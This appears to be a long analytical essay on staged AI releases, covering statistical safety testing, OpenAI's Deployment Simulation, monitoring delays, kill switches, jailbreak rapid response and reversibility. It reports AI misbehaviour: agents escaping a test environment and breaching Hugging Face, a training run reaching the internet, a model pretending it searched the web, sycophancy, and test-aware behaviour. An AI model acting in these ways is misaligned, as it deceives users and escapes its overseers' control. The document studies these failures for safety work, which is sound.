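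Lindon and colleagues also let the engineers choose a tolerance in advance. The trial ends either when the test finds a difference or when it shows that any difference is smaller than the tolerance. This is a better standard for a staged rollout than "we found no problem", which a developer can always meet by collecting very little data.

No test can find a one-in-a-million harm in 11 seconds, because harms must occur before a test can count them. More common signals, such as users undoing what the assistant did, can give an earlier warning. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a sequential test for such counts. If 20 percent of the traffic goes to a new version that is no worse than the old one, about 20 percent of the errors should come from it, even if total use rises and falls during the day. Repeated use by the same people can make sequential tests less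 reliable. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* reports that standard ones raised too many false alarms with some measures that keep changing as each user provides more data.

AI developers often use one model to judge another model's answers, and the judge can change too. If it becomes more lenient, a trial would show fewer incidents even though the assistant was no safer. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares ways of monitoring such a judge. The usual method, a repeated test on the most recent data, raised false alarms on 75 percent of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67 percent in another. An older method avoided most false alarms but usually failed to detect when the judge became slightly more lenient. A sequential test avoided both problems.

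### Extrapolating from the worst responses

Counting only harms discards information, because it treats a session that nearly went wrong the same as one that was never in danger. Jones and colleagues use such near misses to extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to a larger deployment.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the method's assumption, it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5, 3.4, 2.5, 1.9 and 1.4. The worst query among 100 million would then produce a harmful answer about 4 percent of the time, compared with 1 in a million for the worst test query.

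Small errors grow in such a long extrapolation. If the second measurement had been 2.5 times lower, the forecast would be 0.8 percent, almost five times lower. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on at most 500,000 queries, so forecasts for millions of uses depend on the same pattern continuing. They think it would, and extreme value theory gives some reason to agree, but a developer should treat the result as only a rough warning.

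The experiments covered 10 chemical and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When forecasting the single worst query, the method underestimated 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to expand too soon. Averaged on a logarithmic scale across all test sizes, forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment were off by a factor of about 20 when they started from 1,000 queries.

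These tests mostly used one particular harmful sentence as a proxy, because estimating the probability of *any* harmful answer takes many samples per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model. The researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it.

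Their results also show that testing a single answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely response. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so test results depend heavily on the choice of queries.

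*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour without access to a model's internals. The method generates prompts from an artificial distribution and searches it in steps for increasingly severe behaviour, with as few as 200 evaluations. The paper warns that the estimate applies only to these artificial prompts, not to how often real users will see the behaviour. The estimate is useful for comparing two models, but not for deciding whether the assistant will cause 30 or 3,000 harms a week.

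### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which tests an unreleased model on real conversations. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next response. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. The same counts on real traffic later show how accurate the forecast was.

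The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. The team made its final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the results. The tests on earlier releases were retrospective.

The paper's most prominent figure, 92 percent, measures only how often Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would go up or down when the change was large. It comes from the nine of 20 categories that concern disallowed content and have a comparable older test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Three changes from one model to the next give 27 cases, and in 13 of them the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases (92 percent), and the older test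 did so in 7 (54 percent).

The figure measures only whether the simulation predicted the direction of large changes, so a forecast can count as correct while missing most of the change. For example, the simulation predicted that extremist content would rise, but less than double, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and it rose about 18-fold. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation got 20 directions right and the older test got 16. Because there were only 13 large changes, the true success rate for them could be below 70 percent.

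The forecasts of actual rates were useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. The simulation also did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It did better mainly where rates changed a lot, but those are the cases a developer most needs to know about before release.

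Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and OpenAI can probably reduce these differences. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that rates often varied more between weeks of the same release than from one release to the next, which is another reason not to rely on one week without incidents. Changes that OpenAI made during a release may explain part of this variation.

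Models also have more trouble recognising replayed conversations as tests than they do ordinary tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and almost 100 percent of traditional tests. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is therefore less likely to distort the result.

But the simulation can't show that rare harms are absent. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a session of the assistant counts as one message, a harm at that rate would occur 500 times a week at full release. A *new* kind of misbehaviour would have to be more common than that to be discovered reliably. The team assumed that its audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and calculated that it could then rule out new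 kinds with a rate above roughly 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 230,000 for the same sample. The team's limit is higher because it requires ten examples for detection instead of one, and allows for up to ten new kinds at once.

### What neither method can see

The two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Jones and colleagues' method can cover rarer events, but only for behaviour that the developer already knows how to recognise. Deployment Simulation can reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for only if it is fairly common, so both methods are likely to miss a harm that is rare and unexpected.

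Attackers and new uses undermine Jones and colleagues' forecasts, and they are also a problem for Deployment Simulation. Old conversations contain only attacks on the old model. If the assistant can send email for the first time, no earlier conversation shows what people will ask it to send. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method works after such a jump in what a model can do.

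Consequences outside the conversation are especially important when an assistant can take actions. The OpenAI team simulated about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, with another model imitating the responses of files and programs. When the imitating model had enough information about the original session, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. But simulated actions don't have real consequences, such as a customer losing money. The bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in a similar way, simulating the responses of any tool that would change something. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) says that this catches failed tool calls before they affect customers, but doesn't test how the real systems behave or whether actions have lasting side effects.

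Deployment Simulation also regenerates only one response at a time. Simulating several turns made no meaningful difference in OpenAI's early experiments, but those experiments can't show what happens to someone who talks to a model every day for months. Neither method can find harm that exists only at scale, such as the overloaded booking site, because every replayed session and even the worst query in the sample will look harmless.

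## How fast harm is noticed and acted on

Neither a clean trial nor a forecast can rule out every harm, so a developer should expect some harm to reach users. The damage depends largely on how long the harm continues. This feedback delay has five steps. The table gives invented durations for two harms that the computer-using assistant might cause.

| Step | Deleted emails from a bank | Fraud with a leaked medical record |
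|---|---|---|
| The harm becomes visible to somebody | 2 days | 26 weeks |
| A person reports it or a monitor detects it | 1 day | 3 weeks |
| Staff trace it to the assistant | 1 day | 6 weeks |
| Somebody decides what to do | 1 day | 1 week |
| The fix or withdrawal takes effect | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 1 week | about 36 weeks |

A rollback system that worked within minutes would shorten the first delay by more than a quarter and the second by less than 1 percent. The victim of the fraud will probably complain to a bank or the police, who may not know that an AI assistant had emailed the record to a stranger.

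Companies' procedures tend to cover the later steps of noticing and acting on harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, then external reporting. The harm may have been going on for months before such a procedure begins. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents don't limit this delay either if they start only when the developer learns of the incident.

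Withdrawing access is often quicker than fixing the cause, because staff don't have to understand the problem first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

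### Harms before the fix

A simple approximation shows how the delay interacts with the size of a stage. Suppose monitoring eventually notices a share *r* of harms (the monitor recall). The average number of harms up to and including the first noticed one is then 1/r. For example, if monitoring notices one harm in five, it will take five harms on average before it notices one. After that, harm continues for the length of the feedback delay, *L* weeks. With *E* sessions a week and a harm rate of *p*, this adds pEL harms on average. The expected number of harms before the fix is therefore about

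1/r + pEL.

The next table uses a harm rate of one in a million and a recall of 20 percent.

| People with access | One-day delay | Twelve-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 + 0.07 | 5 + 6 |
| 10 million | 5 + 14 | 5 + 1,200 |

The first term is the same in every cell because the number of harms it takes to notice one doesn't depend on the size of the stage. A smaller stage spreads those harms over a longer time. With 50,000 people, the first noticed harm occurs after ten weeks on average, compared with about eight hours at full release. A small stage limits the number of harms mainly by reducing the second term.

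The value of a small stage depends heavily on the feedback delay. Limiting the assistant to 50,000 people prevents almost 1,200 harms if the delay is twelve weeks, but only about 14 if it is one day. With a one-day delay, the other 9.95 million people may wait ten weeks or more to prevent those 14 harms. That may be worthwhile if the harm is an emptied bank account, but not if it is a misplaced folder.

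The approximation assumes that the developer doesn't expand during the delay. Suppose the first noticed harm happens on the first day of the 50,000-person stage and takes twelve weeks to fix, but the developer expands every four weeks. Four weeks each at 50,000, 1 million and 10 million people add 2 + 40 + 400 = 442 harms, compared with 6 if the developer stays at 50,000 people for all twelve weeks. A stage much shorter than the feedback delay therefore gives little protection against slow harms, even if it has very few users.

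The first term can also grow with the size of the stage if staff can't keep up with the alarms. In the earlier example of a monitor with many false alarms, effective recall fell from 20 percent with 1 million users to 2 percent at full release, which would raise the first term from 5 to 50. If staff act only after three noticed harms, the first term becomes 3/r.

However good the monitoring is, 1/r is always at least 1, so a developer that relies on noticing harm in live use must accept at least one harm. That is too many if the harm could be a catastrophe.

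### Minutes: OpenAI's internal monitoring

The shortest delays that OpenAI has published are for its own research, where it controls the computers and can watch the models closely. It improved this monitoring after agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

In the July incident, at least five weeks passed between the first sign and the breach, and much of that delay came after somebody had seen the problem. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, a team at OpenAI noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. OpenAI later accepted that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

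In August OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that, for likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should also pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This is a good way to speed up decisions, because staff who are unsure have to pause the activity rather than keep discussing it. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

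Stopping an AI system can take much longer than detecting a problem, as an incident in September showed. During training, a model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, apparently describing the same incident, reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but didn't. Staff weren't sure whether it should have stopped, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

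OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The software running the model checks whether a research job still has permission before the job can generate more output. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay comes from storing permissions temporarily, which lets the system handle many requests. If Control Room fails, all requests stop. In September, it could have ended the run about 19 minutes after the breach if the reviewer had decided immediately, but it would have saved much less time if the reviewer had taken two hours to decide.

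OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a new monitoring system with several automated layers, starting with probes of the model's internal activity and ending with a response by people. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with this monitoring in place, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI believes this alert would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents.

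That seems plausible, but an incident the company has already studied is easier to detect than a new one. The replay also tested only whether an alert would have come in time, and earlier alerts hadn't been enough.

We can't infer from these timings how quickly OpenAI would notice harm to the public. OpenAI now also monitors its strongest models in most external settings and has separate systems for shutting down public models. But a user who follows bad financial advice may leave no trace on the company's computers, whereas a model that breaks out of a test environment leaves traces there within minutes.

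### Days: the GPT-4o update

Detecting the problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 took about two days, longer than any other step. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days exposed many people to the update.

OpenAI could have avoided the whole delay by acting on its expert testers' doubts before the launch. But it hadn't specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its deployment tests measured it.

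The positive results from users outweighed those doubts, but the results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks that this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then used the same kind of rating to help judge the update in a small trial. High ratings could mean that the model had become more useful, or only that it had become better at getting high ratings. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

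Ratings can mislead even if nobody trains on them. Suppose a new version of the assistant asks for fewer confirmations. Approval rises from 80 to 84 percent of sessions because people save time, while the harm rate rises from one in a million sessions to one in 10,000. In a week with 1,000 users and 10,000 sessions, the new version gets about 400 more thumbs-up and causes about one harm. Even if the person it harms gives a thumbs-down, the average hardly changes. If the harm is a private file sent to the wrong address, that person will probably give a thumbs-up, because the task looks finished.

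User approval helps show whether people like a product, but to monitor safety, a developer needs signals closer to the harm, such as users reversing a payment or asking how to recover a file. The developer should also check whether these signals predict harm confirmed later. If users who later report fraud reversed no more payments than other users, a low number of reversals in the next trial is no reason to expand the release.

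After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trial results are good. It also planned an optional early test phase in which users could give direct feedback. Both changes would make it easier to act on concerns that don't show up in ratings, although someone still has to take those concerns seriously.

### Months or years: dependence, lost skills and hidden misuse

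Some harms build up so slowly that the people affected may not connect them to the system. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports on a study of 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less contact with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but not the amount of use, so lonely people using it more may partly explain the result. Four weeks is also a short time to study a habit that may take a year to develop.

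A loss of skill among an AI system's users can fail to show up in its logs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the AI was introduced, and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop. If the AI did cause it, even perfect monitoring of the AI would have missed it, because the doctors weren't using the AI in those examinations.

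An AI developer can sometimes learn about such harms sooner by testing what users can do without the system. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and those who couldn't averaged 67 percent. The experiment doesn't show how much the difference would matter after a year at work, but it quickly produced a warning sign that ratings of the assistant might never have revealed.

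Misuse can take just as long to discover. Suppose someone has the computer-using assistant set up fifty fake online shops. Each session looks like ordinary work for a small business, and the people who lose money have never used the assistant. The developer may find out only if the police examine the fraudster's computer a year later. The developer could shorten this delay more by arranging for banks and police to share information than by reading more sessions.

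If a harm takes six months to develop, the developer can avoid holding everyone back that long by continuing to follow the earliest users while access widens. If the first group started eight weeks before everyone else, the developer could see the harm in that group eight weeks before it appears in the rest. The other users would already have had 18 weeks of exposure, but the developer might still be able to stop the harm from developing further. A longer gap between the groups gives more warning, so the developer should stay in contact with the first group and avoid replacing it entirely with new people.

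### Quiet periods when harm is delayed

*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) is about what a planner should do when past actions may already have triggered a catastrophe that nobody can see yet. In the model, the planner controls a quantity such as the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. A catastrophe begins once the quantity exceeds an unknown threshold, but it becomes visible only after a random delay. Liski and Salanié call the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe the "legacy" of the past.

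For a staged rollout, the quantity could be the number of people with access. Suppose the developer expands to 1 million people and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this has started a harm that depends on scale. If the probability of having started it is π and the delay is exponentially distributed with an average of *D* weeks, the probability after *t* quiet weeks is

π exp(−t/D) / [1 − π + π exp(−t/D)].

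| Average delay | After 4 quiet weeks | After 26 quiet weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 12 weeks | 15% | 3% |
| 52 weeks | 19% | 13% |

With an average delay of a year, four weeks with no sign of harm lower the probability only from 20 to 19 percent. The rule of three addresses a different problem, in which a longer trial helps because it contains more sessions. Here the developer could record 40 million sessions with no sign of harm in four weeks and still learn almost nothing, because the evidence hasn't had time to appear.

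How long ago a rollout reached its current size matters as well as the size itself. Suppose two assistants each have 1 million users and no visible harm, but one reached that number a year ago and the other last week. If a harm takes twelve weeks on average to become visible, the probability that the expansion has triggered one is about 0.3 percent for the first assistant and still close to 20 percent for the second. The developer of the second would be wrong to cite the first as evidence that a million users is safe, unless the two systems are very similar.

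The right response to a high legacy depends on whether there is still time to reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the quantity at which the planner would stop experimenting if every result were visible immediately with the quantity the planner would choose if the catastrophe were certain to come. If the second quantity is lower, a high legacy calls for caution. The planner may cut back, wait until the legacy has fallen, and then expand again, possibly beyond the earlier level. If the second quantity is higher, a high legacy makes the planner less cautious, because it is better to enjoy the benefits before the catastrophe arrives.

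The cautious case seems closer to most AI releases, since fewer users usually means fewer victims. For example, a developer that has expanded quickly from 50,000 to 1 million people could return to 50,000 if it worries about a slow harm. If nothing appears in the following months, it can expand again. In the model, returning to a level the planner has already tried creates no new risk of crossing the threshold. This is less true of AI, because the developer may have changed the system in the meantime.

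A developer shouldn't be too quick to assume that the fatalistic case applies to its own product. Even if a leaked file is already on thousands of computers, the developer should still keep the assistant from leaking more files. The planner in the model also counts everyone's losses, whereas a company may gain from expanding now while others bear much of the later damage.

### Repairing jailbreaks quickly

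A developer has less reason to keep a stage small if it can fix problems within a day of noticing them. Researchers have studied this idea most directly for jailbreaks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block whole families of them, rather than rely on a defence that withstands every attack from the start.

The researchers tested six kinds of jailbreak on three models, including GPT-4o. They gave each defence a few successful attacks, and a language model wrote about 1,000 variations of each kind. The best defence retrained a filter on these variations and on harmless requests. After one example of each kind, it reduced the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold. For altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the known attacks used another cipher, the reduction was more than 15-fold.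 Retraining made the filter block only slightly more harmless requests.

Suppose a jailbreak for the assistant becomes public during the third stage, and all of the 1,000 hostile sessions a week use it successfully. Without a repair, 12,000 attacks would succeed in twelve weeks. If the developer repairs the filter after one day and attackers switch to variants that succeed one-fifteenth as often, about 930 would succeed. The repair prevents more than 90 percent of the successful attacks, but most of the remaining ones happen after the repair.

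The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, but real attackers keep changing theirs until something works. If attackers take ten days on average to find a new jailbreak and the developer takes one day to block it, the system is open to attack about 9 percent of the time. If better tools cut the average search to one day, a one-day repair leaves the system open half the time. Hurried repairs can also block more legitimate work, as the new classifier did when Fable 5 returned after its suspension.

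Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise harmful answers soon after the model gives them. This is reasonable for a jailbreak that thousands of people share online, but an attacker who keeps a method secret and uses it rarely may escape notice. If monitoring misses four out of five successful attacks, an average of five attacks will succeed before the repair can start.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) includes this kind of response in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and a mathematical model converts this into an estimate of how much misuse the safeguards prevent. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release so that it can respond when the risk rises. This is better than only promising to fix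 jailbreaks quickly, because a repair that takes a week may be adequate for one threat and useless against another.

To stop an attack, a repair has to arrive before the attacker can finish. A repair made within a day could interrupt someone who needs the model's help every day for two months. It would have been too slow for the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. If one answer gives an attacker the missing step for making a poison, blocking the jailbreak an hour later is too late because the attacker already has the answer.

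## What can be undone after release

Withdrawing a model doesn't take back the answers it has already given. People who call a release "reversible" may mean that the developer can cut off access, that the developer can recall every copy of the model, that somebody can repair the harm already done, or that users and institutions can manage without the system again. A release can be reversible in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a developer could disable a computer-using assistant for everyone within an hour, but that wouldn't make a medical record the assistant had leaked private again.

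### Cutting off access

A developer can usually cut off access to a hosted model quickly, because every request goes through computers it controls. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that neither model had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic disabled it on the government's order.

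### Recalling the model

Nobody can recall open weights. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. A leak can have the same effect, as with Stable Diffusion in 2022, so a developer can recall a hosted model only while its weights remain secure.

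In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

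OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025. Since it couldn't add safeguards later, it tried to find out beforehand how dangerous other people could make them. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The company's safety advisers concluded that even these versions stayed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. Testing these versions gives much better evidence of the risk than testing the unaltered model, but it covers only the methods that OpenAI could use in 2025. Somebody may apply a better method to the same files years later, when OpenAI can no longer respond.

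*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends worst-case tests of this kind. It adds careful filtering of training data and tools for tracing harmful models, because prevention may fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that an open release can make hosted systems less safe, since attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

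Some control remains after a model's weights are released. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale use of AI runs on rented computers, so cloud companies could check who rents thousands of chips and shut down harmful operations. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. But the smaller gpt-oss model runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, which cloud companies cannot monitor.

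Limiting how many people receive a model's weights doesn't make the release much easier to undo. If a developer gives the files to 1,000 people and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent. A developer that wants to publish weights should therefore run the earlier stages with hosted access and make publication a separate, final decision. The hosted stages can show how people use the model, but the developer has to run tests to learn how altered versions behave.

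### Repairing the harm

Shutting down a system can stop further harm, but it doesn't repair the harm already done. OpenAI shelved the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face break-in. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reports that the attack also reached other businesses, none of which had chosen to use the model. Shelving it couldn't restore the security of anything its agents had already accessed.

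Harm to people's privacy can be even harder to repair. Suppose a student uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and posts it online. The developer can close the student's account and block similar requests within an hour, but other people will keep sharing the picture. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its cause. Remediation is still worthwhile when containment has failed, because it protects other people from the same harm.

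A developer can design a system so that some of the harms it causes can be repaired. The assistant could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and payments to new recipients for a day, just as it moves deleted mail to a recoverable folder. These delays let users correct many mistakes before anyone suffers a loss, though they don't reduce the number of mistakes the assistant makes.

### Going back to life without the system

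GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed most users' access to the older model. Many protested, and within days OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the qualities people liked and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1 percent could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. A petition to keep the model reportedly drew more than 20,000 signatures, according to National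 Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 13 percent described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27 percent described an emotional bond with it. Lai concludes that taking away people's choice helped turn private complaints into a protest about rights, although the study shows only an association. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concludes that a technically newer model doesn't necessarily replace the old one for its users. Both samples come from a campaign hashtag, so they show why people objected but not how many users felt the same way.

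Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that users' attachment to a model shortens the time a developer has to make safety changes without strong resistance. The evidence is limited to 150 posts from two days, but the argument is plausible because OpenAI gave in to users within days in August 2025. OpenAI had named less emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. People who rely heavily on a chatbot may be both the ones a safety withdrawal is meant to protect and the ones a sudden withdrawal hurts most.

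Keeping both models available for a time can make the change easier, and Naito recommends it. Some business and education customers kept GPT-4o in custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI gave more notice for later retirements from ChatGPT, with 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Long notice works well for an outdated model, but it keeps a dangerous one in use. If the assistant causes one harm per million sessions at full release, 90 days' notice allows almost 1,300 further harms.

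Institutions can also lose the ability to go back to working without AI. If AI caused the drop in Polish doctors' detection rates, switching it off would leave patients worse off than before the hospitals adopted it, at least until the doctors regained their skills. A developer could look for such problems early by paying a few hundred users to go without the assistant for a week and seeing which tasks they can no longer do.

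### What partial reversibility means for the schedule

The earlier two-period model treated withdrawal as either complete or impossible. Let ρ now be the share of the later net loss that withdrawal prevents (an earlier formula used the same letter for the similarity between sessions). A harmful system that stays in use causes a net loss of d − b in the second period, so a loss of (1 − ρ)(d − b) remains after withdrawal. If release to everyone always reveals the harm, it is worth

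b − μd + δ[(1 − μ)b − μ(1 − ρ)(d − b)].

Full release is therefore better than never releasing when

μ < (1 + δ)b / [d + δb + δ(1 − ρ)(d − b)].

The table again uses b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. The last two columns give the best first stage when early use is most informative (k = 20).

| Later loss that withdrawal prevents | Full release beats no release if μ is below | Best first stage at μ = 0.2 | Best first stage at μ = 0.35 |
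|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.388 | 100% of users | 19% |
| 50% | 0.304 | 25% | 15% |
| 0% | 0.25 | 17% | 13% |

A developer that sees a one-in-three chance of harm should prefer full release to no release if it can undo the release completely, but not if withdrawal would prevent only half of the later loss. In the second case, the developer needs more evidence before a full release, and a small trial can provide that evidence. At μ = 0.35 and ρ = 0.5, a trial with 15 percent of users is worth 0.41, while immediate full release is worth −0.29.

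Optimists also have a reason to stage a release when it can be only partly undone. At μ = 0.2, releasing to everyone at once is best only if withdrawal prevents at least 63 percent of the later loss. So the developer should take the steps that are easy to undo first and demand stronger evidence before taking the others. It could let the assistant draft emails before allowing it to send them, and send emails before allowing it to make payments. If the developer ever publishes the weights, it should do so last.

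The ability to repair harm matters separately from the ability to withdraw the assistant, because ρ covers only the second period. If withdrawal is complete and the developer can also repair half of the first period's damage, the limit on μ rises from 0.388 to 0.655. Holding payments for a day could therefore justify an earlier release even if it doesn't make the assistant easier to withdraw.

### Withdrawing only part of a system

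O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of "deployment corrections", which a developer can combine. The table's examples include limits that developers set before release as well as later corrections.

| Correction | What the developer can do | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some accounts, or admit only approved ones | Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 before everyone else in June 2026 |
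| Limit the amount of use | Cap requests per hour or the number of users | The first Claude for Chrome pilot admitted 1,000 people |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the model's memory of a conversation, or limit how much it does on its own | Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a stricter filter |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or block tools such as web browsing | In September 2025 ChatGPT began moving some sensitive conversations to other models |
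| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut its power, or destroy it | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 |

A partial withdrawal can be better than a complete one. In the example, a harmful system has a value of −3 per period if it stays in use (a benefit of 1 minus damage of 4) and 0 if the developer shuts it down. Suppose that blocking the assistant's banking functions removes 80 percent of the damage and 10 percent of the benefit. The value is then 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, slightly better than a shutdown. If the block removes only half of the damage, the value is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and a shutdown is better. The developer therefore needs to know which function causes the harm. If it doesn't know yet, it can impose a broad restriction first and narrow it later.

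Access limits are useful even for a system that has been safe for a long time. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises each user's hourly request limit, which makes new kinds of agents practical, and people soon use them for political manipulation and cyberattacks. The company returns to an earlier stage of deployment by restoring the old limit for everyone except approved customers in critical services. Most ordinary uses remain intact.

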